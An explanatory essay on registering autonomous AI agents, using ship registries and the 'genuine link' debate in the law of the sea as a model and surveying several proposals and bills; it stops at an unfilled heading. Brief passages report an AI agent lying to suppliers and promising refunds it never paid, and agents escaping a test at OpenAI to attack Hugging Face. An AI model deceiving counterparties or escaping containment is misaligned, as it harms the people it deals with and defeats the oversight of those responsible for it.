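# What ship registries and stateless vessel law suggest about registering autonomous AI agents

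## What does registering a ship do, and why compare it with registering an AI agent?

When a state registers a ship, it enters the ship in an official record, gives it the state's nationality and becomes its flag state. Registration determines which country's law applies on board and which government must ensure that the hull is sound and the crew competent. It also indicates which state has the right to protect the ship under international law, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (the United Nations agency for shipping).

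Ships need a nationality because no country governs the high seas, roughly the waters beyond the zones in which coastal states have rights. On land, a country's law applies because the country controls the territory. The main treaty on the subject, the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), bars every state from claiming sovereignty over any part of the high seas (Article 89) and opens them to the ships of all states, including states with no coast (Articles 87 and 90). With only these rules, a collision or a killing a thousand miles from land would fall under no particular country's law. UNCLOS prevents this by basing jurisdiction on the ship's nationality instead of its location.

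Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, calls a ship's nationality a legal fiction that serves to allocate authority among states. Some lawyers used to explain it by treating the ship as a floating piece of its flag state's territory. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the law doesn't need that theory but finds it revealing, because territory carries duties as well as rights. The jurist Meyers had drawn the same parallel from the Island of Palmas arbitration, in which Max Huber held that a state with exclusive authority over land must protect other states' rights there. By the same reasoning, a state that keeps foreign officials off its ships must control those ships itself.

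The word "nationality" is a little misleading when applied to a ship. As Cavalcanti de Mello Filho points out, a ship is property and lacks the legal personality that people and companies have. So a thing can be registered, and have a state responsible for supervising it, without being a legal person.

### What UNCLOS asks of a flag state

Under Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), every state sets its own conditions for registering ships and granting them its flag, and must issue documents to the ships it accepts. The article also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but UNCLOS doesn't define the phrase, and lawyers still argue about what it means.

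The conditions for registering a ship vary widely. The IMO guide distinguishes closed registries, which take only ships tied to the country through ownership or crew, from open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. Some states choose not to register ships for international trade at all. No binding treaty governs the registration process itself. A 1986 United Nations convention on it will take effect only once forty states with more than a quarter of the world's tonnage have joined, and fifteen had done so by March 2020.

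Article 92 limits a ship to one flag and gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas. The ship may not change flags during a voyage or in a port of call unless its ownership or registry really changes. A ship that uses two flags for convenience can claim neither, and other states may treat it as a stateless vessel, meaning a ship without a valid nationality. According to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, the one-flag rule exists because having several nationalities would subject a ship to conflicting national laws and could let it escape every state's jurisdiction.

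Exclusive jurisdiction is a strong protection. After a collision on the high seas, Article 97 allows only the flag state, or the accused seafarer's home state, to prosecute or discipline the people in charge, and no other state may detain the ship, even to investigate. Exclusive jurisdiction has specific exceptions. For example, any state may seize a pirate ship, and a warship may board a foreign ship on certain suspicions, including that the ship has no nationality.

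In return, Article 94 requires the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. The state must keep a register of ships' names and particulars, have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, ensure that the master (the captain) and officers are properly qualified, and hold an inquiry into serious accidents on the high seas. Another state that has clear grounds to think the flag state has not properly controlled a ship may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate and, "if appropriate", act.

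All of this assumes that someone on board can take orders from the flag state. Opinio Juris' *Is the Captain a Code* (2026) describes the master as the "personal jurisdictional pivot" through whom the flag state reaches the ship, and warns that remote servers and algorithmic systems are dispersing the decisions the master used to make. Shipping has begun to face, on a smaller scale, the problem that AI agents pose.

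### Putting a ship on the register and taking it off

In the United Kingdom, whose procedure is a fair example, the owner of a merchant ship first fills in a form that the registry uses to check whether the ship and owner are eligible. The regulations on applications, in *Part VI Registration* (2020), require the applicant's name and address and enough information to identify the ship.

The UK Ship Register's *Merchant Vessel New Registration (Part 1)* lists the paperwork required. Proof of ownership is a bill of sale or, for a new ship, a builder's certificate. A company that owns a ship must also send its certificate of incorporation. The registry also requires a tonnage survey from the last twelve months, a document on safe crewing levels, and certificates covering liability for damage. The fee is £153 for five years.

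A ship arriving from another register also needs a deletion certificate from the old register, or a written promise to produce one within six weeks. This is how the one-flag rule works in practice, though a registrar who accepts a promise may be relying on the owner's word for a few weeks.

The registry then has to link its file to the physical ship, so it issues a "carving and marking note", which tells the owner how to mark the ship. The Isle of Man Ship Registry's *Registration of Manx Ships and Yachts* describes the same stage there. The registry allots an official number, and an authorised person certifies the marks. This person is usually a registry surveyor or someone from a classification society (a private body that inspects ships). After a satisfactory survey, the registry issues the certificate of registry, and the ship can sail under the flag.

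A ship's relationship with its registry continues after registration. The UK Ship Register gives each merchant ship two named contacts, one for administration and one for survey and inspection, who remain assigned to it for as long as it is on the register.

Under *The Merchant Shipping (Registration of Ships) Regulations 1993*, the registrar may end a ship's registration if the owner asks or if the ship has sunk or been scrapped. The registrar may also remove a ship against the owner's wishes, for example if it turns out never to have been eligible, if its condition is so poor that keeping it registered would be inappropriate, if a penalty has gone unpaid for more than three months, or if the owner has failed to answer a summons. When a ship is removed at the owner's request or after its destruction, the registrar issues a closure transcript and notifies any lender with a mortgage on the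 ship, and the owner must surrender the certificate.

### Four functions of registration

Together, the treaty and the procedure serve four functions. Neither lists them, so the division is an inference, but it is useful because a registration scheme can serve some of the functions and neglect the others.

Registration identifies a ship. An inspector can use the official number, the marks and the tonnage survey to match a hull to a file. Besides the national numbers, the IMO runs numbering schemes for ships and for the companies that own and manage them, and the main treaty on safety at sea makes both schemes compulsory.

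Registration also identifies who is responsible for the ship. If a ship wrecks a pier, the number on its hull is of little use to the pier's owner unless it leads to a person or company to sue. According to the preamble to the 1986 United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships, the flag state has a duty to ensure that those who manage and operate a ship are "readily identifiable and accountable".

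Registering a ship also places it under supervision, because Article 94 gives one particular government a continuing duty to inspect it and, where necessary, correct problems. Many other registers create no such duty. A land registrar, for example, records who owns a field but doesn't have to check how the owner farms it.

Finally, registration grants access that the registrar can take away. A registered ship may sail under the registering state's flag and carry the papers that foreign officials will ask to see. In Britain, an unregistered ship cannot obtain the certificates it needs for international voyages. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes the same arrangement in the professions, where lawyers, doctors and securities brokers have to register and the state can punish misconduct by withdrawing the registration.

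### What an AI agent is, and what it lacks

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, accounts or money to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

In Stockholm, for example, the San Francisco startup Andon Labs put an agent nicknamed Mona in charge of a café, according to Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026). The agent runs on Google's Gemini model. People make the coffee, and the agent handles almost everything else, from hiring to stock. According to a staff member in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's printing of the same report (2026), its instructions were short: run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if necessary. The agent then set up contracts, including one for electricity. At the company's shop in San Francisco, another agent chose the products, prices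 and opening hours, interviewed applicants by phone and picked the staff, blooloop reports.

This is recent. Hadfield notes that the agents available in mid-2025, such as OpenAI's Operator, could not buy groceries unless the user typed in a name and card details.

Suppose one of these agents cheats a supplier. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude did something similar in an earlier Andon Labs trial, a simulated vending-machine business, where it promised refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. A supplier to the San Francisco shop would at least know whom to pursue, since Andon Labs signed the lease and, Fortune (2026) reports, formally employs the two workers the agent hired. But the supplier would know this because Andon Labs is running a public experiment under its own name, not because a register required the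 company to identify itself.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, once proposed testing an AI system by telling it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. An agent that could do this would sign supply contracts, arrange warehouses and insurance, and hire people where it needed them. Hadfield asks who the other party to those contracts would be. The obvious candidate is the user who gave the instruction, but a supplier who has dealt only with the agent and cannot find out who the user is has no one to serve with legal papers. If the customer were a company, the supplier could look up an address for serving them in the corporate register.

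The function most plainly missing for such an agent is a public record of who answers for it. Its identity, by contrast, is partly recorded in an email account, a payment method and the logs of a cloud host, though even these can leave doubt about which agent acted. Fortune describes each Andon Labs business as a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) expects billions of agents that merge, split and dissolve, leaving courts to ask "Which AI did it?" Identifying the agent would still not give a court a defendant. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes an identifier, which establishes that an agent was involved, from a fuller registration that ties the agent to an identified legal person.

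Judging by how these businesses run, supervision and access are patchy too. Food inspectors can visit the café, but their concern is the kitchen, and no equivalent of a flag state has a general duty to inspect the agent. Access is controlled by gatekeepers, which are businesses whose services agents need and which can refuse them. A bank can close an account, for example, and a cloud host can end a contract. At present each gatekeeper has to decide alone, with no common register to check.

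Investigators can sometimes find an agent's principal without a register. After agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that investigators eventually traced the attack to OpenAI. The case shows that tracing is possible after the damage, at least when the principal is a large and well-known company. It is less reassuring for a small supplier with an unpaid invoice and no forensic team. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu also expect harder cases, in which a malicious principal covers its tracks or an agent has no human principal at all. In August 2026 they concluded that the infrastructure to identify, track and control agents was still lacking, much as *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) had found a year earlier.

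### Why ships, of all things

Most writers on agent registration use models other than ships. Hadfield draws on the corporation, Hadfield and colleagues on passports and licence plates, and Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, on corporate law and the numbering systems of finance. Shruti Rajagopalan is an exception. An abstract by Rajagopalan in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) combines rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers into a scheme with layers for registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, tracing throughout the agent's life, and suspension.

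Rajagopalan starts from a problem close to the supplier's. The paper sorts agents into three groups: those that one firm builds and deploys, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those for which nobody can identify either. Five doctrines of liability each fail at some point in the third group, because there is no one to hold liable. The Stockholm café belongs in the second group, since Google supplies the model and Andon Labs runs the agent. Rajagopalan also argues that legal personhood for agents is neither necessary nor sufficient, which is consistent with the maritime practice of registering ships as property.

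Another reason to look at ships, though it is an inference, is that they spend much of their working lives abroad, where foreign officials must decide how far to trust a certificate that another government issued. A vehicle registry works mainly inside one country, backed by that country's police and courts. When an agent's principal lives in one country, its servers are in a second and its customers are in a third, the customers are in much the same position as those foreign officials. Shipping has dealt with this problem for a long time, often badly, and its failures may be more useful to a designer of agent registers than its successes.

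The comparison is limited because servers, unlike ships on the high seas, always stand on some state's territory, where that state's law already applies. Finding the responsible people and getting states to cooperate is therefore a bigger problem with agents than any absence of law.

The table below matches the parts of ship registration with those of AI agent registration. The comparison still needs testing, and the right-hand column gives the first doubt about each match.

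| Shipping | AI agents | Doubt to test |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | AI agent | A ship is a single object; an agent can run as many copies |
| Owner | Principal | A principal may be unknown, or may not exist |
| Flag state, acting through its registrar | Registrar | A flag state has courts and inspectors; an agent registrar might only keep a list |
| Certificate of registry | Credential (a digital proof of registration that others can check) | A genuine credential could pass to the wrong agent |
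| Port | Gatekeeper | States control access to ports; most gatekeepers are private businesses |
| Stateless vessel | Unregistered AI agent | Statelessness has consequences in the law of the sea; being unregistered has no settled meaning for agents |

The comparison between a flag state and an agent registrar looks the weakest. UNCLOS requires a state that registers a ship to supervise it as well, but nothing requires whoever registers a software agent to do the same. The identity scheme that Hadfield and colleagues describe, for instance, relies on third-party registries and industry standards and needs no new government body. A supplier could use it to find out whom to sue, but it leaves open who, if anyone, has a duty to inspect the agent before something goes wrong.

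## What has been proposed for registering AI agents?

A company that does business in an American state has to name someone there who will accept legal papers if it is sued, so claimants don't have to track down its shareholders. Hadfield, who supports registering AI agents, argues that those trading without close human oversight will need something similar, and that the law should require them to have a public, durable and traceable identity.

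The information a register must hold depends on who is liable for an agent's acts, which Hadfield leaves to legislatures to decide. If the law makes the user or the developer of the underlying model liable, each entry must name an accountable person or business and give an address for legal papers. If the law makes the agent itself a legal person, able to own property and to sue and be sued, the entry must identify the agent and list its assets. Hadfield adds that such an agent would also need assets or insurance to pay successful claims.

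Hadfield would make the register public because private registries cover only their own members and the parties to a transaction. For example, a photographer whose pictures an agent copies without permission never agreed to join the agent's registry and may not have heard of it.

Registration would also give the state some control over the agent. If businesses had to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, a registrar could quickly destroy the agent's commercial value by revoking its entry. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch", though it would stop only the agent's trade, and the software could keep running.

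Alan Chan and colleagues made an earlier, less ambitious proposal in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They suggested giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that people dealing with it could look up information about it. They expected the businesses that deploy AI systems to issue the identifiers, and hoped that demand from users and others would encourage this. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) classes the proposal among the approaches that could connect an agent's act to a human but couldn't distinguish one agent from another.

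### A company for the agent to run

Arbel and colleagues think the law will need to do both. They expect agents to run for longer with less monitoring, and sometimes to do harm without asking or telling anyone. Penalising the owner may then achieve little, because the owner didn't make the decision. They argue that taking away resources the agent needs for its own goals might work better, whether or not the agent is conscious. But a court would have to be able to tell agents apart to penalise the right one.

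One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The law would require its owners to be identifiable humans. The owners would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could then pass narrower permissions to other agents. For example, a purchasing agent might be allowed to order stock up to a fixed sum.

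A contract or loan application would count as the A-corp's act only if it carried the certificate. A supplier could therefore trace a certified contract to the A-corp, and through it to the owner, without knowing which of several dozen agents had negotiated the price.

Arbel and colleagues expect competition to eliminate badly run A-corps. A manager that hands out permissions carelessly will lose money and computing power to agents with other goals, and its A-corp will fail. The survivors should be those whose agents pursue a consistent set of aims, and they would respond to fines much as an ordinary company does. A-corps don't exist yet, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this forecast.

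An agent doing something illegal would also have every reason to leave off the certificate, and competition wouldn't change that. An agent would need the certificate to sign a lease but not to break into a server. The A-corp therefore looks better suited to disputes over contracts and property than to cyberattacks. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be sufficient even for the uses it suits, and they consider how the law might require it.

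Hadfield and colleagues report that President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed legal personhood for agents in roughly this form, in a bill that was before the Argentine Congress in August 2026. A similar proposal in Delaware, from July, would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company". Hadfield and colleagues are not convinced that agents need personhood. They note that existing law on liability, property and companies may be enough to hold someone accountable, and that owners could use an agent's separate legal personality to escape liability.

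### Hiding the principal's name until someone needs it

A public register of agents and their principals would expose a lot of private information. A competitor might learn what a company was buying, and a stranger might learn which clinic someone's agent had contacted. Hadfield and colleagues compare the risk to that of a passport, which can link a person to a record of their travels.

An alternative design came out of a workshop in August 2026, where twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, industry, regulators and standards bodies worked on infrastructure for agents. An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would tie it to a principal and issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In digital identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each party sees a different identifier, so two shops can't compare records to follow the same customer. Like a licence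 plate, the identifier reveals little by itself, but someone with a reason to trace the agent could send a request to the registry.

The registry would also hold an "agent profile" that would name the principal and the company that provides the agent, set out what the agent may do and who authorised it, and list the agent's components, including the AI models it uses and the evaluations they have undergone. Other details could vary by industry. A neutral third party could keep the sensitive parts in escrow and release them only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm.

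Businesses would choose how much to check. A shop selling socks might ignore the agent's identity or only confirm that it had an identifier, while a bank handling a large transfer could demand proof of authority or the principal's name. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start without new legislation, because the checks are optional and most of the necessary technical standards exist or are being developed.

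That is an advantage over a scheme that has to wait for a legislature. But the workshop's design is hard to square with Hadfield's own case for a public register, because the victim of a hacking agent never has the chance to ask for an identifier, and a principal who means harm can decline to register. The design would help honest parties trust each other, and it would help investigators when the wrongdoer had registered, but it might do nothing for the photographer in the earlier example.

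### Agents as registered property

*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Natasha Blycha and six co-authors, describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which is closer to ship registration. AULA treats an AI system as a legal object, as the law treats a ship, and ties it to one or more identified legal persons. The paper's definition of an agent covers drones, robots and the copies an agent makes of itself.

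The case for registering AI agents rests on a gap in the technical standards. Engineers have developed protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, and systems that check whether an agent has permission to enter a network. These can show that somebody gave an agent access, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether whoever granted the access had the authority to do so. For instance, an employee might give an agent a working password for the company's payment system without being authorized to approve payments.

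AULA would attach a "smart legal instrument" to each registered system. This is a set of legal terms that software can evaluate while the agent runs. The terms can incorporate whatever legislation and court decisions apply when the agent acts. A ship's certificate of registry provides no such check on the master's orders before the crew carries them out.

*Law at the Speed of AI* envisages an independent legal registry, with government helping to make registration a condition of economic participation. It advises organisations to admit only registered agents, and it treats revocation as a legal "kill switch" that ends an agent's authority. This makes AULA the most demanding of the academic schemes. Courts, legislators and software engineers would have to agree on how to express legal terms in code. The paper lists the registry's governance, legislative basis and practical performance as open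 questions, and acknowledges that participants who stay outside the framework also limit it.

### An identity that no registrar can revoke

In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) takes almost the opposite view of a registrar's powers. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that Drake submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the Task Force has not adopted this one as a standard. It will expire on 30 April 2027 unless Drake updates or replaces it.

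The design borrows from the system that manages internet domain names. A governance authority sets policy, one registry operator keeps the central database, and competing registrars enrol agents and issue credentials. Each agent keeps its permanent identifier if it moves to another registrar, much as a ship keeps its IMO number when it changes flag. The single database prevents an agent from using the same hardware to get a second identity elsewhere.

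The hardware matters because software can create new identities very easily. At the two highest levels of assurance, an agent must prove that it controls a physical device whose manufacturer vouches for it, such as the security chip in a computer or a separate security token. Each device can support only one identity, so someone who wanted a thousand identities at those levels would need about a thousand devices. Agents can qualify for lower levels with weaker evidence, and for the lowest level while running on software alone. An agent's level is openly visible, so a bank could refuse any agent below the top two.

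The record holds the identifier, its status, the current registrar and the history of the devices or keys behind it. A public lookup service lets others consult the registry. The record doesn't cover the agent's behaviour, which Drake leaves to reputation services and to the businesses that deal with the agent. An agent can also enrol without a human operator. A supplier could therefore use the registry to confirm that an agent is the same one that paid on time last year, but might have nobody to sue if it stopped paying.

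No one in the system may erase or revoke an identity. If the governance authority strikes off a bad registrar, that registrar's credentials lose their backing, but the agents it enrolled can transfer to another registrar. Drake presents this as protection against the failure or misconduct of any one organisation. It also means the registry can't remove a dangerous agent, which is a large part of a registry's purpose in the other proposals. Banks and websites could still refuse the agent, each on its own judgment.

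### Warner's register of providers

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the most developed proposal in the U.S. Congress on 21 July. Its nickname, the AI AGENT Act, abbreviates a longer title, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*. Its main aim is to promote competition. Large platforms would have to let customers use other companies' agents to shop, post and manage their accounts, and registration is a condition of that access.

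The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, would have providers of AI agents register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents used the interfaces that large platforms would have to maintain. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. A provider is anyone who operates or offers AI agents, including a person who runs one purely for their own use. Warner's office (2026) describes the result as a registry for trusted AI agents, but its entries would be for providers, and one entry could cover any number of agents.

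Under the draft, the FTC could allow providers to register by self-attestation. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. It is unclear from the draft whether a provider's agents could operate in the meantime. If they could, platforms might be relying on the provider's word for almost six months. By comparison, a British registrar may rely for six weeks on a shipowner's promise of a deletion certificate.

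In return for access, agents would owe their users duties like those of a trustee. An agent would have to protect the user's data, act with the care of a prudent person, keep records of its actions and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. Users couldn't waive these duties. The FTC could deregister a provider for breaches and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. This is closer to a flag state's continuing supervision of its ships than anything in the workshop's design, although the FTC would supervise companies rather than inspect every agent.

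The draft has less detail on what the register would contain. According to CyberScoop, providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, would find or develop ways for others to verify an agent's identity and registration status.

Registration would be compulsory only for agents that want guaranteed access. A platform may turn away an agent whose provider hasn't registered, but the draft doesn't require it to, and CyberScoop reports that the FTC couldn't bar platforms from dealing with providers that don't meet the requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the introduced bill doesn't address agents that control the user's own web browser and deal with the platform as if they were the user. Such agents might never need the special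 interface or the registration that goes with it.

The bill wouldn't solve the supplier's problem either. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill doesn't specify when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. If a user asks for a good hotel in New York and the agent books a far more expensive room than the user expected, the register might help the hotel find the provider, but other law would have to determine who pays.

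Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face when presenting the bill. But the agents in that attack had escaped from a test at OpenAI and were not shopping on consumers' behalf on a large platform, so the registration requirement probably would not have applied to them. The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it in July. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

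### A driver's licence without a register

In September 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. As IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes it, the bill would direct NIST to write standards and guidelines for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling AI agents, but it has no register. Gottheimer said the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country".

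These standards would be most useful to an organisation trying to understand its own network. A hospital may not know how many agents it has, because an employee can switch one on and an outside supplier can include one in its software. The standards could help the hospital find those agents, check who built them and cut off their access. A patient or supplier outside the hospital would still have no public record to consult. NIST guidance is generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires people to follow it.

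### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has come closer to a government register of agents themselves. In June 2026 it announced that it would be the first country to give AI agents personal ID numbers, as Stan reported in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (2026). The numbers were intended to let people use an agent without giving it their entire digital identity, which Estonians use to log in to services and sign documents.

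Estonia already has a system through which one person can authorise another to act for them, and the plan would extend it to AI agents without making them legal persons. Some foreign headlines announced that Estonia was giving bots legal rights. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) calls this a misunderstanding, and the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, has said much the same. The code is supposed to help people distinguish their own acts from those of a machine acting in their name.

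Estonia's government first planned to let individuals and companies register several agents each. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that ministers have narrowed the plan. At first, only individuals will be able to register, and only one agent each. The government will see how this works before going further, so companies such as Andon Labs would have to wait. A shared register would link the code to the person, so that authorities could check whose agent had acted.

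Officials allowed 12 days for comments on the draft, and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers all criticised it, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent eleven pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. No ministry had approved it by the deadline. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve it.

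Cybernetica's main objection is that registering an agent wouldn't make it secure, as its development manager, Arne Ansper, told the broadcaster ERR. The agent would also need a strong way to prove its identity and to sign, comparable to the ID card or mobile systems that Estonians use. According to Daily Baltic, Ansper warned that Estonia's overall security could fall if people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection.

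Vahtras answers that people are already taking these risks. They let agents read their email and review their bank balances, and some share credit card details so an agent can buy a flight. That is a good reason for the state to act, but it doesn't fully answer Ansper's point. A code can help show whose agent acted only if the agent can prove the code is its own.

Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on codes for AI agents on 12 November 2026, but the bill needs a vote in parliament to become law. It would amend the Public Information Act and let people register a code, according to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), so registration would be voluntary. The government's stated aims go beyond identifying agents and include making their actions safe and controllable, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). Some critics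 dismiss the plan as a publicity stunt.

### Registers of models, developers and high-risk systems

Several existing or planned AI registers cover something other than agents. For the café in Stockholm, a register of models would list Google's Gemini once, however many agents ran on it, and a register of developers would list Google. Only a register of agents would list Mona and identify Andon Labs as its principal, so the café's suppliers could learn from it whom to pursue.

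Hadfield proposes a register for models as well as one for agents. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly suggested that developers register their most advanced models with a national government before deploying them. Developers would disclose the computing power and data they used in training, the model's size, its test results, and what they knew about its abilities and risks, but they wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. The disclosures would be confidential because they are meant to inform officials, whereas an agent register has to be at least partly open because people outside government need it to bring claims.

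Hadfield notes that China already has registration regimes for algorithms and chatbots. The European Union's AI Act instead bases registration on how people use a system. Under Article 49, providers of most high-risk systems will have to enter them in an EU database before putting them on the market. Software that selects job applicants can count as high-risk, so the rule might cover an agent like Mona because it handles hiring. It would not cover an agent that only ordered milk. New York's RAISE Act targets the developers of the most advanced models, regardless of which agents their customers run.

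Even with all of these registers, a government might be unable to connect a particular agent to its principal. Hadfield found no registration regime specific to AI in the United States. Estonia expected to be the first country to give agents their own numbers, but registration there would be optional. On that evidence, compulsory registration of agents remains a proposal.

| Scheme | What goes on the register | Responsible person | Compulsory? | What registration brings | Latest reported status |
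|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's agent register | The agent | User, developer or, if the law allows, the agent itself | Yes | Ability to trade, which a registrar could withdraw | Academic proposal |
| A-corp | A legal entity that agents run | Identifiable human owners | Its proposers think voluntary adoption is insufficient | Power to own property, make contracts and go to court | Academic proposal; similar bills in Argentina and Delaware |
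| Pseudonymous identifiers | The agent and its profile | A principal, whose name the registry normally withholds | No | Easier dealings with cautious businesses | Workshop design, August 2026 |
| AULA | The AI system, as a legal object | One or more legal persons | Yes, as a condition of economic participation | Legal authority to act, subject to revocation | Academic proposal, November 2026 |
| Agent Identity Registry System | The agent's identifier and the history of its devices or keys | None necessary | No | A permanent identity | Individual Internet-Draft, October 2026 |
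| AI AGENT Act | The agent's provider | The provider, with a link to the agent's operator | Only for guaranteed access to large platforms | Access on the same terms as a human user | In Senate committee, July 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No register | None specified | No duty to register | Standards for finding and controlling agents | House bill, September 2026 |
| Estonia's agent code | A code for one agent per individual | The individual | No | A way to tell a person's acts from an agent's | Cabinet approval, 12 November 2026 |

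## Must a registrar have real control over what it registers?

The proposals for agent registers describe in detail what a register should record, but contain less about what a registrar must be able to do before anyone should rely on its entries. Lawyers have argued over the same point in shipping for seventy years, mostly by debating the term "genuine link". UNCLOS requires such a link between a ship and its flag state, but doesn't define it or specify what happens if it is missing.

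### How the requirement lost its penalty

After the Second World War, shipowners increasingly chose the flags of Panama, Liberia and Honduras, which had lower taxes and lighter rules. Trade unions feared that these states could not properly supervise foreign-owned ships. The International Law Commission, a body of independent experts that drafts treaties for the United Nations, was then preparing rules for the high seas. *The Meaning of the "Genuine Link" Requirement* (Churchill and Hedley, 2000) traces the Commission's drafts. It was written for the International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body that campaigns against open registries.

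The Commission began with a minimum ownership test. Its 1955 draft let each state set its own conditions for registration, but other states would have had to recognise a ship's nationality only if the ship met this test. A privately owned ship could pass if nationals or residents of the flag state owned more than half of it, or if its owner was a company formed and registered there. Any foreigner willing to set up a local company could have qualified under the second option.

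In 1956 the Commission abandoned this test because national rules varied too much and because it thought the criteria could not prevent abuse. It adopted a looser idea from the Netherlands and made other states' recognition of a ship's nationality depend on a "genuine link" between the ship and its flag state. Some members doubted the value of so imprecise a rule, but most preferred a vague criterion to none. The word "genuine" probably came from the *Nottebohm* case of 1955, in which the International Court of Justice refused to let Liechtenstein bring a claim for a German-born businessman who had become its citizen but had visited only a few times. Churchill and Hedley point out that the court looked at ties such as home, family and sentiment, which are little help in assessing a ship's link to a state.

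Under the 1956 draft, other states could refuse to recognise a ship's flag if the link was missing. Governments removed that consequence at a conference in Geneva in 1958. Critics, including the United States, West Germany, Liberia and Panama, asked what non-recognition would mean in practice, such as whether a foreign navy could board the ship and whether the ship became stateless. They also thought it odd to let each state set its own registration conditions and then let others reject the result on a ground that nobody had defined. Liberia's attempt to delete the clause failed in committee by 39 votes to 13, but the full conference later voted to delete it by 30 to 15, with 17 abstentions.

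The resulting Convention on the High Seas kept the link and added that a state must effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over its ships. In 1982, UNCLOS separated the two requirements, leaving the link in Article 91 and moving control to Article 94. Churchill and Hedley think the drafters only wanted to avoid repetition. Neither treaty included a penalty to replace the one in the 1956 draft.

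### The convention that never took effect

Governments tried again in the 1980s, this time through the UN Conference on Trade and Development. Developing countries hoped that tighter rules would phase out open registries and bring more of the world's ships under their own flags. They wanted a ship's owner, operator, manager and crew to be nationals of the flag state. Many richer countries had supported the genuine link in 1958, but by then a growing number of their shipowners used open registries. These countries preferred a test based on supervision.

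As a compromise, the 1986 United Nations convention required a state to choose between "appropriate provisions" for national ownership and national crewing for a "satisfactory part" of the crew, with no minimum figure for either. The convention is more definite about accountability. A shipowning company with no base in the flag state would have to appoint a representative there who could accept legal papers and meet the owner's responsibilities. People with a legitimate interest would be able to find out who owned and operated a ship, and the flag state would need its own competent maritime administration.

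The convention needs forty parties to enter into force. Its status page, the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies sur les conditions d'immatriculation des navires*, lists fifteen, the most recent being Morocco in 2012. The parties must also have 25 per cent of world tonnage between them, and Churchill and Hedley calculated that the eleven parties at the end of 1999 had about 1.4 per cent. No traditional maritime power or open registry had joined by then. Liberia joined in 2005, but Panama and the Marshall Islands have not.

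The developing countries that had pressed for the treaty got a much weaker text than they wanted. The negotiations suggest this was because open registries had little reason to accept limits on their business, and shipowners in the traditional maritime states benefited from that business.

A stricter ownership rule probably would not have improved supervision much. In the 1980s Spanish fishing firms set up companies in Britain and used them to acquire boats that could fly the British flag and fish under Britain's quotas. Britain responded in 1988 by requiring at least 75 per cent of such a company's shareholders and directors to be British citizens living in the country. It defended the law before the European Court of Justice partly by arguing that the genuine link required it, and the court rejected that argument. One of the court's advisers, Advocate General Mischo, noted that Britain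 applied the test only to fishing boats. If ownership were necessary for a genuine link, Britain would have needed the same rule for its other ships.

### The *Saiga* judgment

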